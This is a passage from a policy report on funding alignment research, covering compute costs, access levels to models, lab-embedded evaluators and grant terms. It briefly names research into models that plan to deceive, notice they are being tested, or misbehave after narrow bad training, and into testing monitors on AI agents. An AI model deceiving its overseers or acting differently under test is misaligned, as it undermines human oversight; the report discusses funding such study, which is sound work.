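A new entrant can win an award and still lack the computing power or the suitable model it needs to do the work. It may also have to pay its researchers for months before the government pays it. These problems arise with every funding instrument, but prizes make them worse because contestants pay for everything themselves.

### What an experiment costs

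The cost of an alignment experiment depends mostly on whether researchers use an existing model, retrain one or build one from scratch. The estimates in the table are based on assumed prices of $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $3 an hour to rent an AI chip.

| Experiment | Assumed size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing monitors on an AI agent that a company sells access to | 300 coding tasks in 10 versions, 3 million tokens each, all run three times | $54,000 |
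| Retraining an existing model to see how its behavior changes | 100 training runs, each using 8 chips for a day | $58,000 |
| Training a medium-sized model from scratch | 1,000 chips for 30 days | $2.2 million |

The first two rows are close to two real figures. The seven finalist systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used an average of $51,000 each in computing and AI models over six days. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for retraining models on the company's service.

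A team that wins £300,000 (about $400,000) for a year and employs two researchers at £100,000 each, including overheads, has £100,000 ($133,000) left for computing. That pays for two experiments of the first or second kind, with a little left over, but only 6% of one of the third kind. A small team can therefore do serious work on existing models, as long as it doesn't waste a big experiment. By the rough estimate in the first section, Anthropic spent about $200 million on safety computing in one quarter. That is 1,500 times this team's computing budget for a year.

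### Where public programs get computers

Winners of Britain's Alignment Project can get credits for cloud computing and for using companies' models, on top of cash. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes a "substantial compute budget" with Amazon Web Services and other providers, and says applicants can ask for dedicated hardware if their work needs extra security. Credits let newcomers start without owning any machines, but they can't pay a salary, so a funder should count them separately from cash.

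The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in 2024 to give researchers and educators shared computing power and datasets. NSF later announced a center to run the resource and connect federal partners, researchers and educators. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a bill called the CREATE AI Act would formally establish the resource. Until Congress passes such a law, a university planning a three-year project can't be sure the resource will last.

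Britain's public supercomputers include Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 AI chips. If the government reserved 1% of those chips for alignment research for a year, the computing time would be worth about $1.4 million at $3 per chip-hour. Split evenly among the Alignment Project's 60 winners, that would be about $24,000 each, or about 40% of the cost of the retraining experiment in the table.

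But a separate application for computer time can undo the benefit. If a team has a 7.5% chance of a grant and then a 50% chance of getting the computer time it needs, it has less than a 4% chance of doing the project. A funder can avoid this by awarding money and computing together, as the Alignment Project does and as AI Forge does with its separate budget for cloud computing. Funders should also publish how many chip-hours applicants asked for and how many they got. Without those figures, nobody can tell how often a lack of computing stops a project.

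Public supercomputers also limit researchers to models they have copies of, and the frontier labs keep most of their best models on their own systems.

### Which research needs which access

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets during training. Researchers can study a model without access to its weights, but they can investigate fewer questions about it.

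| Level of access | What the researcher can do | Research that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts and read answers | Testing whether a model manipulates users |
| Raw reasoning | Read the full text the model writes before it answers | Checking whether a model plans to deceive or notices that it is in a test |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Testing whether safeguards survive retraining |
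| Weights | Record and change what happens inside the model | Interpretability, such as building a lie detector |
| Training records | Compare earlier versions of the model and inspect its training data | Finding out when and why a bad habit appeared |

(Fine-tuning does not always require the weights, because a company can retrain the model on a customer's behalf.)

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show. If a model won't explain how to attack a computer network, it may lack the ability, or it may only have learned to refuse. Researchers can retrain it on a few examples and see whether the ability appears. Thinking Machines Lab also wants researchers to study why training a model on one narrow bad task sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated situations, and whether that could happen by accident.

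Newcomers can get the first four levels most easily from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The nonprofit evaluator METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

Training records are harder to find because many developers release a model's weights without its training data. A public program could help. NSF is paying $75 million, and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million, for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. The institute published the training data for its earlier models. If it does so again, alignment researchers could trace a model's behavior to specific documents without asking a company for the data.

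Even then, results from open models may not carry over to the most capable systems.

### Inside the labs

Labs already let selected outsiders test models before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

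Anthropic went further in October, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff work in the company's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

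METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that, by METR's own account, has several plausible interpretations. Redactions in the earlier pilot had hidden little that was important to METR's conclusions, so deeper access may mean that more of what evaluators learn is secret.

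In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning.
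- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models at all.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

Apollo has a team of six for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding makes the company look bad.

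Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, but if it is long, the public could learn about a model's problems only after a newer model has replaced it.

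These arrangements give outsiders a better view of the labs but do very little for new entrants. METR works with both companies. SecureBio, which already tests models for the US government and the EU, is also one of Anthropic's evaluators. Labs want experienced people they can trust with secrets, and newcomers have had no chance to gain that experience or show they can be trusted.

Staying independent is also expensive for assessors. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, apart from computing, equipment and a place to work. Six weeks of unpaid work for four people costs about £46,000 at the £100,000 a year assumed earlier, so a group without donors can't afford it. A government could pay for the work so that more groups could take part without depending on the companies they assess.

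A government can also act as a go-between for grantees and labs. UK AISI says its staff have priority access to top models. A grantee could write an experiment and test it on an open model, and the institute's staff could then run it on a restricted one and return the results after checking them for secrets. Statistical agencies do something similar for researchers who need answers from confidential records. The labs would have to agree, and they could withdraw if they disliked the results, but one agreement with the institute would be much easier to get than sixty separate ones.

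### Spending first and being paid later

The Alignment Project pays teams monthly, only after they have spent the money and reported on their milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance (UK AISI).

Suppose the team with £300,000 for 12 months spends £25,000 a month and reports at the end of each month. If the funder takes a month to check each report and pay, the first £25,000 arrives at the end of the second month, when the team has already spent £50,000. The team then spends another £25,000 before each new payment, so its unreimbursed spending reaches £50,000 every month until the project ends.

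The gap grows to £100,000 if a missed milestone holds up two payments, or if the team buys £60,000 of computing in the first month and spreads the other £240,000 evenly over the year.

| Payment terms for a £300,000 grant | Most the team has to finance | Most the funder could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly in arrears | £50,000 | Nothing |
| Monthly in arrears, with two payments held up | £100,000 | Nothing |
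| £50,000 in advance, then monthly, with the advance deducted at the end | Nothing | £50,000 |
| Everything up front | Nothing | £300,000 |

(The funder's loss is what it has paid for work that the team hasn't yet done.)

A new nonprofit with £20,000 in the bank can't pay its staff in the second month if it faces a £50,000 gap, which a university would hardly notice. The nonprofit might not get a grant at all, because UK AISI checks applicants' finances and rejects those that look unstable. This check protects public money, but it also favors organizations that have had money before. If a project can't be completed, the funder may also ask for a partial refund, which a small team can't easily absorb.

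An advance of two months' spending would remove the gap at little cost. If all 60 projects lasted a year, the advances would total £4.5 million. Lending that sum for a year at 5% interest would cost the government £225,000, less than 1% of the fund. Some teams would fail and not return the money, but the government could reduce these losses by limiting advances to small organizations, which need them most and usually have smaller grants. These organizations should get an advance by default, since newcomers may not know they can ask for one.

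### Overheads and legal hosts

The Alignment Project covers all of a project's eligible costs, including a share of rent, administration and computer systems. Applicants can choose among three ways of calculating these overheads. If an organization adds 50% to its direct costs for overheads, a £300,000 grant leaves £200,000 for research. If it adds 15%, the grant leaves £261,000, and the extra £61,000 could pay another researcher for about seven months.

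UK AISI won't pay for training because it expects teams to already have the skills they need. This rule fits badly with a program that invited people who had never worked on alignment. An economist who needs a month's course in machine learning can't charge it to the grant but may hire a collaborator who knows the subject.

The lead applicant must also have an employment contract throughout the grant with the organization that receives the money. PhD students can take part, but most can't lead a project because their universities don't employ them. Independent researchers can apply, and the institute decides case by case whether to match them with a host organization that receives and manages the grant.

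Having a host solves the legal problem but creates others. The funder's agreement is with the host, which can charge overheads and takes responsibility for any collaborators. The host, as the grant recipient, also owns the resulting intellectual property, so an independent researcher should agree with it in advance on who will own what. A professor who moves to another university loses the grant, because the agreement ends. A government could choose a few hosts before the call opens and publish their fees and standard terms, so that researchers can pick one quickly.

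Companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, which gives a private investor a share of the company. A business that has received more than £315,000 in certain British grants over three years may be ineligible, a rule that happens to favor newcomers.

### When labs help pay

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's £27 million. Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic are also partners, alongside three governments' AI institutes and several charities and investors (UK AISI). OpenAI's money is enough for about 12 projects at the average grant of £450,000.

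OpenAI says its funding does not influence how the institute selects projects, and only increases the number of "already-vetted" proposals that can get money. The timing supports this, because the institute had designed the call and shortlisted applicants months before OpenAI announced its grant. In AI Forge, by contrast, the companies helped write the research agenda. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's money.

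But OpenAI's promise goes further than the program's own rules. Any funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to its grants (UK AISI). Whether researchers need permission to publish can also depend on who is paying. The institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. It could add a rule that no company may choose individual projects or delay publication, and could publish which funder paid for each project. In a second round, applicants would know from the start that labs were paying, and the labs could have a say before the call was written.

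Research on other industries gives reasons to be careful about company funding. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Fabbri and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, found that company funding also tends to steer researchers toward questions that matter to the company, such as those about products it can sell.

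The first finding applies most directly to evaluations, where a lab would be paying for a test of its own product. METR and Transluce seem to agree, since they refuse payment for such work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the companies they evaluate, and OpenAI's agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A mathematician with a grant from a pooled government fund is in a much safer position, because no company picked the project and the results probably won't help or hurt any particular model.

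Influence on which questions get studied is harder to rule out. Labs may prefer to support a fund whose topics suit them, and researchers who hope for a lab job or another grant may avoid embarrassing the labs. A fund that relies on companies for much of its budget would also struggle to replace them, so officials might hesitate to annoy them.

On the other hand, OpenAI's money probably broadened the first round by letting the institute fund more of its shortlist. OpenAI could have spent the same £5.6 million on its own staff, who already have models and computers. It says it wants outside work on ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and the economists and mathematicians among the winners match that description. Because the company's share was a fifth and its money arrived late, the gain in projects seems larger than the risk to their independence.

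Free credits may influence what researchers study more than cash does. A team that gets £50,000 of credits for one company's models will probably study those models, build its software around them and learn little about other companies' models. The British government could reduce this effect by buying credits from several companies and letting researchers switch between them.
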